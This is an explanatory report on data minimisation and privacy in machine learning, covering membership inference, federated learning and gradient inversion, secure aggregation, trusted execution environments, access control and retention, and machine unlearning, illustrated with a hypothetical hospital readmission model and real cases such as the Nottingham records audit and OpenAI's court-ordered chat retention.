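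Spacing out the frames lowered detection by almost ten points at the wider setting and reduced leakage by two points. Each clip still contained ten frames, and the same people were visible in them. A second measure of leakage fell more clearly, from 0.396 to 0.321, but blurring reduced it to 0.211. Removing the background was worse than blurring on every measure.

Aslam and colleagues recommend the last row as the best compromise. Blurring alone is a close alternative that detects slightly more on this footage and leaks slightly more. The labels for private traits came from a different set of videos, because the pedestrian footage has none. The procedure, rather than the recommendation, carries over to other systems: measure accuracy and leakage for every candidate, discard any that another beats on both, and choose among the rest. The hospital group could do this with its age bands and postcodes,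 measuring leakage with an attacker who tries to recover the original values.

### Fewer records, seen more often

Cutting rows can make membership inference easier, because a model that learns from fewer people usually fits each of them more closely. *Membership Inference Attacks against Machine Learning Models* (2016) found that the attack was generally less precise for categories with more training data. *Membership Inference Attacks and Defenses in Classification Models* (2020) found that training on 30,000 small colour photographs instead of 10,000 cut the attacker's greatest advantage from 0.130 to 0.084 on a dataset with ten categories, and from 0.317 to 0.194 on one with a hundred. Defences designed against membership inference reduced the advantage more than the extra data did.

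Tobaben, Ito and colleagues (2024), in *Impact of Dataset Properties on Membership Inference Vulnerability of Deep Transfer Learning*, studied image classifiers that start from a general model and learn a new task from a small dataset. They define the attacker's advantage as the share of members correctly flagged minus the share of outsiders wrongly flagged. On average, this advantage shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/√S, where S is the number of training examples in each category, so four times as many examples roughly halve it. For the most exposed individual, the same increase reduces it by less than a third.

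If one patient in ten is readmitted within 30 days, the hospital group has 2,000 readmissions to train on. Stopping at 10,000 patients would leave 1,000 readmissions, and on this pattern the attacker's average advantage over the remaining patients would grow by about 40%. Nobody has tested the pattern on a readmission model, and Tobaben and colleagues expect models trained from scratch to be more vulnerable than theirs.

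Keeping more records isn't a practical defence either. They estimate that a classifier with two categories would need 19,000 examples in each to keep the average attack's success within the limit that differential privacy guarantees at an ε of 1, if the attacker may wrongly flag one in a thousand people whose data wasn't used in training. Doing the same for the most exposed person would take about 7 million, even if the attacker may wrongly flag one in ten. Differential privacy also makes it harder to cut records, because it needs extra data.

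The effect of training on fewer records depends heavily on how long the training lasts. A training program often processes a fixed number of examples, so each record comes up more often when there are fewer of them. If the hospital group's program processes 200,000 examples, each patient comes up ten times in a dataset of 20,000 patients and 80 times in a dataset of 2,500. Hayes and colleagues found that their attack improved when a language model trained twice on half the data. They also tested a larger model during ten passes over the same text, and the attack's AUC rose from 0.573 after the first pass to 0.797 after the tenth. In both experiments, the improvement came from the attacker's less certain guesses. When very few false alarms were allowed, later passes did not help the attacker and sometimes made the attack less successful.

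When Hayes and colleagues trained on each text only once, the AUC peaked at 0.753 with about a million texts and stayed under 0.7 for both much smaller and much larger sets, so smaller sets were not always riskier. This is probably because one pass over a small set is a short training run, which gives the model little chance to fit any text closely. An organisation that cuts its records should therefore also shorten the training, or stop when the error on separate test records stops falling, and then run a membership attack on the resulting model.

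### Fields that a bias test needs

In the census example, race was removed because the model predicted employment almost as well without it. Without race, however, nobody can check whether the model makes more mistakes about one racial group than another. The model can still treat the groups differently, since fields such as education may be distributed differently among them. If minimisation has worked, an auditor can't reliably infer the missing field from the others. In the same example, an attacker guessing people's sex from the coarsened records had an error rate of 0.48, close to chance, and an auditor with those records would do no better.

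Cutting records also weakens the test, even if the field is kept. Suppose the readmission model catches 70% of readmissions overall, and the hospital group wants to know how well it works for an ethnic minority that makes up 5% of patients. With all 20,000 patients, the minority accounts for about 100 of the 2,000 readmissions, and the hospital group can measure the share the model catches among them to within about nine percentage points. With 2,500 patients, the minority accounts for 12 or 13 readmissions, and the margin grows to about 25 points. The hospital group could then fail to notice that the model catches only half of the minority's readmissions.

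A stopping rule based on average error may also stop data collection once error has levelled off for the majority, even if it is still falling steeply for a small group. Shanmugam and colleagues point out that the GDPR's requirement of adequate data may sometimes mean collecting more data about such groups. They discuss an earlier system that fits a separate curve to each category of data to find which categories need more. Minimisation can also expose a minority more than others. Ganesh and colleagues warn that it tends to delete data that resembles the majority, so more of the values for unusual people stay in the table.

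The conflict eases if the organisation treats bias testing as a separate purpose with its own minimum of data. The hospital group could train without ethnicity but keep it for a separate set of test patients, let only the testers see it, and delete it afterwards. The test set has to be large enough to cover small groups, so this exception to minimisation may involve thousands of people. The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, makes a similar exception for high-risk systems. Their developers may process sensitive data to detect and correct bias if other data would not be enough, but must delete it when the work is finished.

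### Text from the web

Most of these methods are designed for tables, but the text used to train language models has no columns. Staab and colleagues (2023) leave text to future research. Developers of large language models have cruder tools. They can filter out whole sites or kinds of content, delete duplicates, and remove identifiers such as phone numbers.

Filtering, like cutting rows, protects only the people whose posts never enter the training set. A stopping rule is harder to apply because the amount of text that developers consider best grows with the size of the model. Hayes and colleagues followed a common rule of 20 tokens per parameter, which meant about 7 million web documents for a model with 140 million parameters. When they trained models of different sizes on the same 8.3 million documents, the larger models were easier to attack. Limiting the data while the model grows may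 therefore increase the risk to the people whose posts remain in the training set.

The evidence for deleting duplicates is indirect. If a document appears ten times in the training set, the model trains on it ten times in a single pass over the data, and the experiments with repeated passes suggest that this makes the document easier to detect. Duplication may also help explain why researchers could extract long passages of popular books from commercial models in 2026. The developer loses little by removing duplicates, because the model learns almost nothing new from the tenth copy.

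Ganesh and colleagues found that the details left in a table can make up for those removed, and removing identifiers from text has the same weakness. A forum post without its author's name may still mention a small town, a rare illness and the year of a divorce, which together could identify the author.

When a model sees a text only once among millions of documents, the risk to that text appears to be small. Hayes and colleagues took the 1,000 documents that their attack rated most likely to be in the training data, and 713 of them were. They could not extract any of these with meaningful probability, and even the easiest would have taken more than 230,000 attempts for a 90% chance of success. But their largest model had a billion parameters, far fewer than current commercial systems. The hospital group's model for writing discharge letters would also put each document at more risk than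 a model trained on the web. It would learn from perhaps 20,000 letters, probably in several passes, and many of them would share a template, so only the patients' details would differ.

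## Collecting totals instead of individual records

Removing fields and rows from a table still leaves someone holding individual records. When a computation needs only totals, an organisation can collect those instead, as when the hospital group's wards send in weekly counts. Training a model without gathering the records in one place takes many rounds of messages, and someone who reads them can sometimes reconstruct the original records.

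### One round of federated learning

Suppose the hospital group has three hospitals, A, B and C, with 10,000, 6,000 and 4,000 patients, and each keeps its own records. They can still train one readmission model through federated learning, which McMahan, Moore and colleagues (2016), in *Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data*, introduced for phones. One round has five steps:

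1. The server sends the current model to the participants. With millions of phones it picks a random fraction of them. Here all three hospitals take part.
2. Each hospital trains its copy on its own patients, usually for several steps.
3. Each hospital sends back an update, which is the changed parameters or the difference from the old ones, along with its number of patients. The records stay where they are.
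4. The server averages the updates, giving each hospital a weight in proportion to its patients. The average becomes the new shared model.
5. The server discards the individual updates, which it no longer needs, and begins the next round.

Suppose one parameter starts the round at 0.50, and the hospitals return 0.56, 0.48 and 0.53. The server computes (10,000 × 0.56 + 6,000 × 0.48 + 4,000 × 0.53) ÷ 20,000, so the new value is 0.53.

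McMahan and colleagues presented the method as a direct application of data minimisation, since an update serves only to improve one particular model. They also noted that an update can never contain more information than the records it was computed from, and usually contains much less. But an update computed from 10,000 patient files could contain much less information than the full set and still include several complete files. The fifth step also depends on the operator's good conduct, because the server has already received the updates and could keep them.

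### Rebuilding records from an update

A model that predicts the next word on a phone keyboard is a simple example of how one user's update can leak data. *Practical Secure Aggregation for Federated Learning on User-Held Data* (Bonawitz, Ivanov and colleagues, 2016) points out that such a model commonly has at least one parameter for each word in its vocabulary, and that this parameter changes only if the user typed that word. Anyone who reads the update can list the words the user typed by finding the parameters that changed.

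Numerical records can leak too. Many models begin with a fully connected layer of units called neurons. Each neuron multiplies every field by a weight, adds the products and a constant called a bias, and outputs the result if it is positive or zero otherwise. Training uses a gradient, which gives how much the model's error changes for a small change in each parameter. In the simplest form of federated learning, participants send the gradient itself.

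For a single patient, the gradient of each weight is c times the value of the field it multiplies, and the gradient of the bias is c, where c measures how strongly the neuron's output affects the error. If c is 0.2 and the patient is 70 years old with three earlier admissions, the two weight gradients are 14 and 0.6, and the bias gradient is 0.2. The server can recover the patient's age and number of earlier admissions by dividing 14 and 0.6 by 0.2.

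Hospitals compute gradients over batches of patients, so each neuron's gradient mixes all the patients for whom its output was positive. The division still works for any neuron that responded to only one patient. *Cascading Gradient Inversion via LT-Code Inspired Peeling in Federated Learning* (Shariati and Alambardar Meybodi, 2026) showed that an attacker who has recovered one record this way can calculate its contribution to every other neuron's gradient and subtract it. Some gradients that mixed two records then contain only one, which the attacker can also recover. The process repeats until no gradient contains exactly one unknown record.

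The test used a small network with 1,000 neurons in its first layer. The attacker ran the server, followed the protocol and only read one update. The table shows the share of records the attacker recovered exactly.

| Records in the batch | Photographs (ImageNet) | Records from phone motion sensors (HARUS) |
|---|---|---|
| 64 | 99.7% | 100% |
| 128 | 94.7% | 47.5% |
| 256 | 17.5% | 11.5% |

The attack also recovers each record's label, which for the readmission model would be whether the patient came back within 30 days. If the server tampers with the model before sending it out and has some similar data to use in the attack, it can recover complete batches of 512 motion records. Unusual records are the easiest to recover. In one batch of 256 images, the attack recovered 61 before it stopped, and most of them were unlike the rest of the batch. In a hospital, the most exposed records would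 probably be those of patients with rare combinations of conditions.

These results come from conditions that favour the attacker: an untrained network, a fully connected first layer and a single gradient. In real systems, participants usually train for several steps before sending anything, and *Exploring the Vulnerabilities of Federated Learning* (2025) found that this makes reconstruction much harder. Shariati and Alambardar Meybodi leave training over several steps to future work.

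Researchers also disagree about how well a different attack works, in which the attacker searches for an image whose gradient points in the same direction as the gradient the participant sent. Geiping, Bauermeister and colleagues (2020), in *Inverting Gradients*, used it to rebuild recognisable photographs from single gradients of trained networks, and reported that several images were recoverable even from a gradient averaged over 100 images. But Valadi, Beerens and colleagues (2025), in *Practical Feasibility of Gradient Inversion Attacks in Federated Learning*, concluded that the search is unlikely to succeed against modern image systems, even with one image per batch, if the server doesn't tamper with the model.

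That conclusion does little to reassure the hospital group, because its model takes a table of fields, probably straight into a fully connected layer. The one advantage of tables used to be that errors in a reconstruction were hard to spot, since a blend of two patients looks like a plausible third, whereas a person can see that a reconstructed photograph is wrong. *No More Guessing* (Diana, Xu and colleagues, 2026) describes an attack that removes this advantage by including a mathematical test of whether it has isolated exactly one record. The attack recovered exact records and outcomes from large batches of table data. It requires the server to alter the model over several rounds and each participant to send a single gradient computed on all its data.

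Larger batches and more local steps therefore lower the risk, but whoever runs the server usually chooses both settings. A hospital that doesn't trust head office with its records has no good reason to send it raw updates.

### Secure aggregation

Secure aggregation reveals only the sum of the raw updates to the server. Suppose hospitals A, B and C are treating 12, 7 and 5 patients for tuberculosis, and head office needs the total. Each pair of hospitals agrees on a secret number, called a mask, over a channel that the server can't read. A and B choose 40, A and C choose 11, and B and C choose 23. In each pair, one hospital adds the mask to its count and the other subtracts it.

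| Hospital | True count | Masks | Number sent |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 12 | + 40 + 11 | 63 |
| B | 7 | − 40 + 23 | −10 |
| C | 5 | − 11 − 23 | −29 |
| Total | 24 | 0 | 24 |

Each mask is added once and subtracted once, so the masks cancel in the sum. The server receives 63, −10 and −29, none of which is a real count, and adds them to get 24.

With ordinary numbers, a very large or very small message could hint at the true count. Bonawitz and colleagues avoid this by using remainders. If the total is certain to be below 100, each pair draws its masks at random from 0 to 99, and everyone keeps only the remainder after dividing by 100. The three messages become 63, 90 and 71, which add up to 224, leaving a remainder of 24. Every message from 0 to 99 is equally likely, whatever the hospital's count.

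Model updates are masked the same way, with a separate mask for each parameter. To avoid exchanging millions of masks, each pair of phones agrees on one short secret and uses it to generate the same long list of random numbers. In the 2016 protocol, with 1,024 phones and about a million values each, a phone sent 1.73 times as much data as it would have without masks.

Two hospitals can work out the third's count if they collude. B and C know the masks that they share with A, so if they see A's message, they can compute 63 − 40 − 11 = 12. Even without the message, they can subtract their own 7 and 5 from the total of 24 once it is public. No protocol for computing sums can prevent this, because the subtraction uses only the total and their own counts. If only B colludes with the server, they can work out that A and C have 17 patients between them, but not how many each has.

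The masks don't all cancel if a participant drops out. If C loses its connection before sending anything, the server has 63 − 10 = 53, which still contains C's masks of 11 and 23. The other hospitals can reveal those masks so that the server can subtract them, and 53 − 34 gives 19, the correct total for A and B. But if C was only slow and its message of −29 arrives later, the server can add 34 to it and learn that C has 5 patients.

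Bonawitz and colleagues solve this with a second mask that each participant draws for itself. Before the round, every participant splits its secrets into pieces and gives one to each of the others, so that only a large enough group can rebuild them. The server may then request the shared masks of a participant that dropped out or the personal mask of one that finished, but never both for the same participant. If the server follows the protocol, the group must include more than half the participants. The threshold rises to two thirds if the server might misreport who dropped out, and to four fifths if it can also read the memory of some participants.

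According to *LightSecAgg* (2021), the standard protocol with N participants can tolerate T colluding participants and D dropouts only if N − D is greater than T. Three hospitals can therefore tolerate one colluding hospital and one dropout. Rebuilding the masks of participants who drop out is also a major bottleneck when there are many participants.

The most serious weakness is that the server may invent participants. If head office pretends to be both B and C and enters zero for each, the total is A's count of 12. This is called a Sybil attack, and Eichner and colleagues describe protecting against it as a continuing challenge for secure aggregation. It is less of a danger among three hospitals that know one another than among millions of phones that can communicate only through the server.

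### Uploading encrypted data to a trusted execution environment

A newer design allows data to leave the device but restricts what anyone can do with it afterwards. It relies on trusted execution environments (TEEs), parts of a processor that run code in isolation, so that even the people who operate the machine cannot read the data inside. In the system that Eichner and colleagues designed at Google, a program called the ledger runs in a TEE and holds the keys to everything that phones upload. The data passes through the system as follows:

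1. The ledger creates a public key, which anyone can use to encrypt data, and a private key, which decrypts it.
2. A phone downloads the public key and an access policy, which lists the programs that may process the upload and how often. It continues only if it accepts the policy and can confirm, from signed evidence produced by the hardware, that the ledger is running the expected code.
3. The phone encrypts its data, ties the policy to it cryptographically, and uploads both to ordinary storage.
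4. A processing program in another TEE asks the ledger for access. The ledger checks the program against the policy, records the use and either provides the key or refuses.
5. The program combines the data from many phones. It encrypts any intermediate result before it leaves the TEE and releases only the final one.
6. When the private key expires, the ledger deletes it, and every copy of the upload becomes unreadable.

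The limit on use matters as much as the limit on access, since without it an operator could run the same count with and without one hospital and subtract to find that hospital's contribution. The ledger enforces the limit on use by keeping its record of past uses together with the private keys, so restarting it to wipe the record would also destroy the keys. An ordinary crash would also make all the data unreadable, so Google runs several synchronised copies of the ledger (Van Overveldt and Ramage, 2025, *Discovering new words with confidential federated analytics*).

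In the first version of this design for training models, phones still computed updates and uploaded them encrypted. In September 2026, *Toward provably private learning from federated data* (Daly, Xiao and colleagues) described Google's newer system, which moves training off the phone.

| | Earlier Google system | New system |
|---|---|---|
| What a phone uploads | A model update for each round it joins | Its encrypted training data, once |
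| Where training runs | On phones, with averaging on the server | In TEEs on the server |
| What hides one phone's data from the operator | Secure aggregation | Encryption, with keys only for approved programs |
| When a phone must be available | During each round it joins | Only for the upload |

Phone availability was a major reason for the change. Phones normally train only while charging and on wi-fi, and the server needs thousands of them at once. When Google trained a Japanese keyboard model the old way, 35.5 million phones were available at some point during the 38 days of training, but only 8.5 million contributed. Another 20.5 million never received a task, and 6.5 million received one but did not finish it. The new system collected 17.8 million uploads in about six days and used all of them.

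Having the uploads in one place also lets the program decide when to use each one. For an English model trained for 5,000 rounds, the old system used some phones' data in up to eight rounds, while the new one used no phone's data in more than three. Because it uses each phone's data fewer times, the program can add less noise for the same differential privacy guarantee.

The third reason is that phones limit the size of the model. In their 2024 review, Daly and colleagues put the practical limit for training on phones at 10 to 20 million parameters, because of the phones' memory, processors and connections. The new system's largest model so far has 10 million parameters, so it has not yet passed that limit, and much larger models may need graphics processors inside the TEEs.

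The change also broadens the definition of federated learning. A widely used definition from 2019 required raw data to stay with the participants. The 2024 review replaced it with one that requires participants to control which computations use their data, wherever those computations run. Of the four data minimisation practices, the new system does worse on focused collection and early aggregation, because complete training examples now leave the phone and Google keeps them for days or weeks. It does better on limiting access, because the old system let the operator add fake participants to the sum. In the new system, a phone can confirm before uploading that the program will add enough noise to protect its data even if every other participant is fake.

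The new system depends more on the hardware, however. Eichner and colleagues exclude physical tampering with the processor from their guarantees, along with side-channel attacks, in which an operator infers secrets from signs such as the timing of operations or the pattern of memory use. Someone who broke a TEE in the new system could read the training data, whereas someone who defeated secure aggregation would get updates and still have to reconstruct records from them.

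Deletion is not fully secure either. A TEE has no trustworthy clock, so an operator who supplied false times could keep a key usable past its expiry date. The 2026 paper describes enforcement of the time limit as best-effort.

The hospital group could use the same design. Eichner and colleagues suggest that institutions that don't fully trust one another could process their data centrally in TEEs, instead of each running part of the training. Hospital C, with only 4,000 patients, would then not have to maintain its own training computers. But encrypted copies of all 20,000 patients' records would be in one place, so the group should still remove the fields the model doesn't need before the hospitals upload anything.

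### What a total or a trained model can still reveal

Secure aggregation and TEEs both hide what goes into a computation, but the result can still expose someone. If head office publishes a tuberculosis total of 24 on Monday and 25 on Tuesday, anyone who knows that the hospitals admitted only one new patient in between can infer that patient's diagnosis. With the keyboard model, the result reveals to the server that at least one person typed a certain word but not who, which is little protection if the word is a rare surname or a password.

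A trained model is also a kind of total, so secure aggregation doesn't stop it from memorising details of individuals, as with Smart Text Selection. Shariati and Alambardar Meybodi note that it doesn't stop membership inference on its own either. Ordinary federated learning gives an attacker more chances, because the server and the participants see a new version of the model in every round and can compare successive versions. A training program inside a TEE could release only the final model, which Eichner and colleagues expect to improve privacy.

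Even then, privacy depends on what the approved program releases. If it publishes exact totals of the ward counts, the table still shows one patient in the psychiatric ward, even though the hardware protects every hospital's input. To prevent this, the program has to apply a minimum aggregation size or differential privacy before it releases anything.

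## Limiting who can reach the data and how long it is kept

Even if the hospital group publishes only totals, it holds medical files, training extracts, saved versions of the model and logs. Minimising this data means limiting who can open it and deleting it once it has served its purpose.

### How an access control list works

An access control list (ACL) belongs to a resource, such as a file, a database table or a saved model. Each rule on the list names a requester, which may be a person, a group or a program, and the operations that the requester may or may not perform. When a data engineer tries to open the hospital group's admissions table, the system goes through five steps:

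1. It establishes who is asking, from a login or, for a program, a digital credential.
2. It finds the rules on the table's list that apply to this engineer or to any group the engineer belongs to.
3. It looks for a rule that permits the operation. Reading, changing and deleting data are separate operations, and so is editing the list itself.
4. If it finds no such rule, or finds one that forbids the operation, it refuses.
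5. It writes the request and the outcome to a log, with the time.

An alternative design, the capability list, attaches permissions to the requester, as the engineering association IEEE explains. An ACL makes it easy to see who can open a given table, but finding everything a departing contractor can open is harder because someone has to search every ACL.

The lists usually follow the rule of least privilege, which gives each requester only the permissions that the work needs. The data security standards of England's National Health Service (NHS) also apply this rule to time, requiring that "access is removed as soon as it is no longer required" (quoted in Shehmar, 2026, *First Witness Statement of Dr Manjeet Shehmar*).

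Organisations usually grant permissions to groups, such as "readmission model developers", rather than to named individuals, because lists of individuals would soon be out of date. A developer who changes jobs loses the permissions on leaving the group. For occasional work, a time-limited grant is safer. An engineer repairing a failed import might get two days' access, which expires without anyone having to remember to withdraw it.

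An access list can also tie access to a declared purpose. In the simplest version, the engineer picks a purpose from a menu before the table opens. This discourages casual browsing and gives auditors a record to check, but the engineer can still lie. In Google's system, which Eichner and colleagues designed, a ledger removes the need to trust the engineer's word by blocking any use that an upload's access policy doesn't list. If the policy's author is careless or malicious, the protection may still be inadequate, although users and auditors can inspect the policy and find the fault.

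Hospitals also need an exception for emergencies. With "break glass" access, a doctor who isn't on a patient's care team can open the record at once by confirming that they have a reason. The system alerts a reviewer, who checks the reason afterwards.

### Permissions for the readmission model

Five kinds of requester work on the hospital group's model and its weekly counts. The feature tables hold the model's cleaned input values, and a checkpoint is a saved copy of the model's parameters.

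| Requester | Raw records | Feature tables | Model checkpoints | Released counts | Logs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Labelling contractor | Read the current batch of letters | None | None | Read | None |
| Data engineer | Read for two days, with approval | Read and write | None | Read | Read processing logs |
| Model developer | None | Read, without names | Read and write | Read | Read training logs |
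| Analyst | None | None | None | Read and publish | None |
| Serving program | Read the model's fields for one patient | None | Read the approved version | None | Add entries |

The labelling contractor reads discharge letters to mark which readmissions the doctors had planned, since a return for scheduled chemotherapy shouldn't count as a failure of care. The contractor needs only the letters in the current batch, with the names removed, and its access ends when the batch is finished.

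The program that turns raw records into feature tables reads the records every night, but the data engineer who maintains it needs to see them only when something breaks. The processing logs should therefore identify errors by row number and leave out patients' values, or they become a second copy of the records.

The model developer needs real feature values, but not the patients' names, to find out why predictions go wrong. Only the developer and the serving program can open checkpoints, because an attacker who has the model's parameters can run stronger membership attacks than one who sees only predictions.

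The wards send in their weekly counts as totals for publication by the analyst, who therefore needs no data about individuals. Anyone can read the counts once they are published.

The serving program makes the predictions. It reads one patient's fields when a ward is about to discharge that patient. It can add to its log but not read it, so an intruder who takes over the program can't collect earlier patients' data from the log. A program that answers staff questions from documents would also need a check on what the person asking is allowed to see.

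None of the five can open or edit the access log. A privacy officer is responsible for it, because people shouldn't be able to alter the record of their own access.

### How access lists fail

Access groups tend to become too broad because managers add people to get a job done and seldom remove them. Someone who joins two groups gets the permissions of both. For example, a data engineer who is also a model developer could match the feature tables, which contain no names, to the raw records.

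Broad access also gives an outsider more to steal. In early 2024 hackers tricked their way into the accounts of advisers at Cap Emploi, a network that helps disabled people find work and shares a system with the French employment agency France Travail. According to the CNIL's *Data breach* (2026), the hackers reached data on everyone who had registered in the previous 20 years, including social security numbers and home addresses. Advisers could open the data of people they weren't supporting, and the logging was too weak to detect abnormal behaviour. The hackers did not reach the complete files, which may include health data.

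In January 2026 the French regulator, the CNIL, fined France Travail €5 million. The agency had identified most of the right safeguards in its own impact assessments before the system went into service, but hadn't implemented them. It has since complied, and the CNIL closed its order in September (CNIL, 2026).

An ACL covers one object, as the encyclopedia entry *Access Control Lists* notes, and a copy is a new object. If a model developer exports a feature table to a shared folder, the copy usually takes on the folder's permissions, so everyone who can open the folder can read it. Derived tables raise the same issue. A list of patients with a high predicted risk reveals something about their health even though it contains no diagnoses. A sensible default is to give each derived table the strictest permissions among its sources and to require a justification for loosening them.

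People who build models need real records, whereas ordinary software teams can usually test on invented data. OWASP AI Exchange's *AI Privacy*, guidance from a software security foundation, warns that AI engineering environments therefore need more protection than usual. They often get less, because developers want to install tools and share files freely.

Misuse by someone with legitimate access is the hardest failure to prevent. Cummings, Desfontaines and colleagues (2024), in *Advancing Differential Privacy*, contrast access control, which keeps the data exact and restricts it to a few authorised people, with differential privacy, which makes the results less exact. Under access control, those people can still read all the data they are permitted to see.

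### A hospital that logged every access

In June 2023 a man killed three people in Nottingham, England, and seriously injured three others. All six were taken to a hospital run by Nottingham University Hospitals NHS Trust, which has about 19,000 staff. The trust granted access by role, so clinicians who could use the patient records system didn't need separate permission to open a particular patient's record. Shehmar, the trust's medical director, explains that restricting records is dangerous in acute medicine because many people may need a record urgently, and that even in planned care nobody can predict everyone who will need it. The trust relied on training, disciplinary rules and a log of every access.

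The log recorded who opened the victims' records, but nobody checked those entries until outsiders asked. In October 2024, almost 16 months after the attacks, a neighbouring NHS trust requested the access data because lawyers for the bereaved families wanted to know who had opened the records. The hospital trust discovered possible misuse only after that request. It did not check the survivors' records until two of them raised the matter through lawyers in March 2025, although its data protection officer had been reporting cases of unauthorised access to the audit committee since at least 2023.

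Nottingham University Hospitals NHS Trust found that 98 people had opened the records of the three who died (Shehmar, 2026, *Second Witness Statement of Dr Manjeet Shehmar*). Reviewers judged that 50 had a legitimate reason and sent the other 48 to formal investigation, which had cleared nine of them by February 2026. In spring 2026 the trust's *Nottingham Hospitals confirms first outcomes of inappropriate access investigations* reported 11 dismissals, 12 final written warnings and two first written warnings. Investigations into access to the survivors' records were continuing.

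So the same permissions let in at least 59 people whom the trust cleared and 25 whom it disciplined. To separate them in advance, the system would have needed a record of who was involved in each patient's care at each moment. The trust did find that it could safely reduce access for front-desk receptionists, who had the same permissions as ward receptionists and now see only where a patient is. The logs were scattered across systems, and a second search covering all the relevant ones produced a third group of staff to review.

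In January 2026 the trust agreed to fund a system that flags suspicious access and to work out how many people it needs to follow up the alerts. This would fix the main weakness, since a log deters people only if they expect someone to read it. As of February the trust was still discussing break-glass access and locked records with its software supplier.

The trust's reason for broad access doesn't apply to the hospital group's model. Ward staff may need a record within seconds, but a model developer can wait an hour for approval, and only a few developers need the training data. The group can therefore use much shorter access lists for training than for care, and a reviewer can realistically read the whole log.

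### Deletion as a limit on access over time

Deleting data prevents everyone from accessing it, including future employees, thieves and courts. The France Travail hackers could reach 20 years of registrations because the agency still had them. It was fined for poor security, not for keeping data too long, but the breach would have exposed fewer people if the agency had kept fewer years of records.

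A retention rule needs a starting event as well as a length. These rules would suit the hospital group:

| Data | The period starts when | Keep for | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labelled letters | The contractor finishes the batch | 14 days | Correcting errors |
| Training extract | The group approves the model | 90 days | Repeating the training if a fault appears |
| Serving logs | The program makes the prediction | 60 days | Checking it against the 30-day outcome |
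| Checkpoints | A new model replaces the old one | 6 months | Going back if the new model fails |
| Backups | The system makes the backup | 35 days | Recovering from a crash or attack |
| Access logs | Someone opens a record | 3 years | Investigating misuse that comes to light late |

The group deletes the training extract after 90 days, but the last backup that contains it survives for another 35, so the data is actually kept for about 125 days. Restoring a backup also brings back records that the group has since deleted. To remove them again, the group has to keep a list of deletions, with record numbers but no medical details, and apply it after every restoration.

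Access logs need the longest retention period because misuse can take a long time to surface. In Nottingham, the logs still covered June 2023 when the audit began in October 2024. The hospital's CCTV system kept recordings for only 31 days, which prevented later misuse of footage of the victims' arrival but also meant the footage was gone by the time anyone asked for it. The logs are also personal data about staff, which is a reason to limit who can search them.

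According to the OWASP guidance, organisations usually keep training data for long periods because they need to retrain their models. The hospital group can avoid this by building a new extract from the medical files each time it retrains, since the doctors keep those files anyway.

Little is known about how well retention rules work in practice. Borovits, Tamburri and van den Heuvel (2026), in *Privacy Engineering*, reviewed 90 studies and found little evidence on how deletion scales or on what organisations do when a legal duty to keep data conflicts with a request to erase it. OpenAI faced that conflict in 2025 over a very large number of people's chats.

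### How long OpenAI keeps chats, and what a court changed

Chatbot users generate personal data every time they type, and how long it lasts depends on which version of the product they use. OpenAI's *How we're responding to The New York Times' data demands* (2025) sets out the company's rules at the time:

| Service | Who controls retention | When OpenAI removes the data | Covered by the 2025 court order |
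|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT Free, Plus and Pro | The user | Within 30 days of the user deleting the chat | Yes |
| ChatGPT Team | Each user | Within 30 days, for deleted or unsaved chats | Yes |
| ChatGPT Enterprise and Edu | The customer's administrators | Within 30 days of deletion | No |
| API, through which other companies build on the models | The business customer, for what its application stores | After 30 days, for OpenAI's logs | Yes |
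| API with zero data retention | Nobody needs to | Never stored | No |

For consumers, the 30 days begin only when the user deletes the chat, and the rules set no limit on how long OpenAI keeps chats that the user doesn't delete. All the deletion periods also had an exception for data that the law requires it to keep.

That exception became important because of a copyright case. The New York Times sued OpenAI in late 2023 for training its models on the newspaper's articles without payment. On 13 May 2025, a federal magistrate judge, Ona Wang, ordered the company to preserve all the output logs it would otherwise have deleted, so that the newspaper could look for evidence. *OpenAI slams court order to save all ChatGPT logs, including deleted chats* (Willison, 2025) points out that the order covered supposedly temporary chats. People with no connection to the lawsuit could no longer rely on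 their deleted conversations being erased.

OpenAI appealed, and the two sides later agreed to end the duty. Wang's order of 9 October 2025 released the company from preserving new logs from 26 September. According to MLex's *OpenAI freed from US chat-preservation order in discovery deal with news outlets* (2025), OpenAI would retain the data it already held, unless it came from the European Economic Area, Switzerland or the UK, and would keep saving the outputs of certain agreed accounts. OpenAI said that only a small, audited legal and security team could open the stored chats, which dated from April to September 2025.

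The publishers went on to ask for a sample of 120 million chats, which OpenAI negotiated down to 20 million, according to Сизов (2026), in *OpenAI приховував докази в судовому процесі щодо авторських прав ChatGPT*. OpenAI submitted the sample in December 2025, with so much blacked out that the court called it unusable. Law360's *OpenAI Accused Of Hiding Evidence In NYT Copyright Fight* reported that in July 2026 the publishers accused OpenAI of deleting logs and asked the court to penalise it. The main case was still awaiting a ruling in November, according to Rijo (2026), in *OpenAI quotes 20 briefs, US government included, against New York Times*.

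Cummings and colleagues had listed governments that demand existing data among the threats a privacy system should plan for. The court excluded enterprise customers from the order. Customers with zero data retention were unaffected because OpenAI had no logs of theirs to preserve. Zero data retention is the more dependable protection, because a court that suspends a deletion schedule still can't recover data that was never stored.

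### Why deleting a record does not change the model

If the hospital group erases a patient's file after training the readmission model, the model's parameters don't change, and it keeps whatever it learned from that file. Machine unlearning is the attempt to remove this influence. *Machine Unlearning for Large Language Models* (Xu, Du and colleagues, 2026) defines exact unlearning as producing the same probability distribution over possible models as training from scratch without the record. A model that refuses to discuss the patient doesn't meet this standard, because the information may still be in its parameters.

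Retraining without the record is the most reliable method. It takes little compute for the hospital group's small model but a great deal for a large language model, so researchers have developed approximations. Many of them adjust the parameters to make the model worse at predicting the text it should forget, while trying to preserve its performance on everything else.

Tiwary, Srivastava and Prathosh (2026), in *Widen the Gap, Hide the Gap*, tested eleven such methods on language models in November 2026. They asked whether each method forgot the data, preserved the model's other abilities, hid the removal from outsiders, and gave the provider evidence of the deletion. None met all four criteria. Only one preserved the other abilities well enough, but it failed to hide the removal, so an attacker could learn that the person's data was once there.

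Tiwary and colleagues then added two steps that brought every method level with a retrained model on hiding the removal and on providing evidence of it. The model's other abilities improved in most cases but still fell short. In the second step, the original model drafts each answer and a filter rejects drafts that are much less likely under the unlearned model. The provider therefore has to keep running a model trained on the deleted data. By Xu and colleagues' definitions, that looks more like suppressing the output than removing the data's influence. The provider also calculates the score used as evidence of deletion, so the person who made the request has to trust the provider.

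Even successful unlearning removes information only from the model. Xu and colleagues point out that the same information may remain in search indexes, caches and the stored memories of AI agents, and that a later update can reintroduce it. Differential privacy is no substitute, because it doesn't remove a particular record in response to a later request.

Regular retraining is the practical answer for the hospital group. If it retrains on a new extract every six months, leaves out everyone whose data it has erased, and deletes each old checkpoint six months after replacing it, a patient's data will influence its models for about a year at most after erasure.

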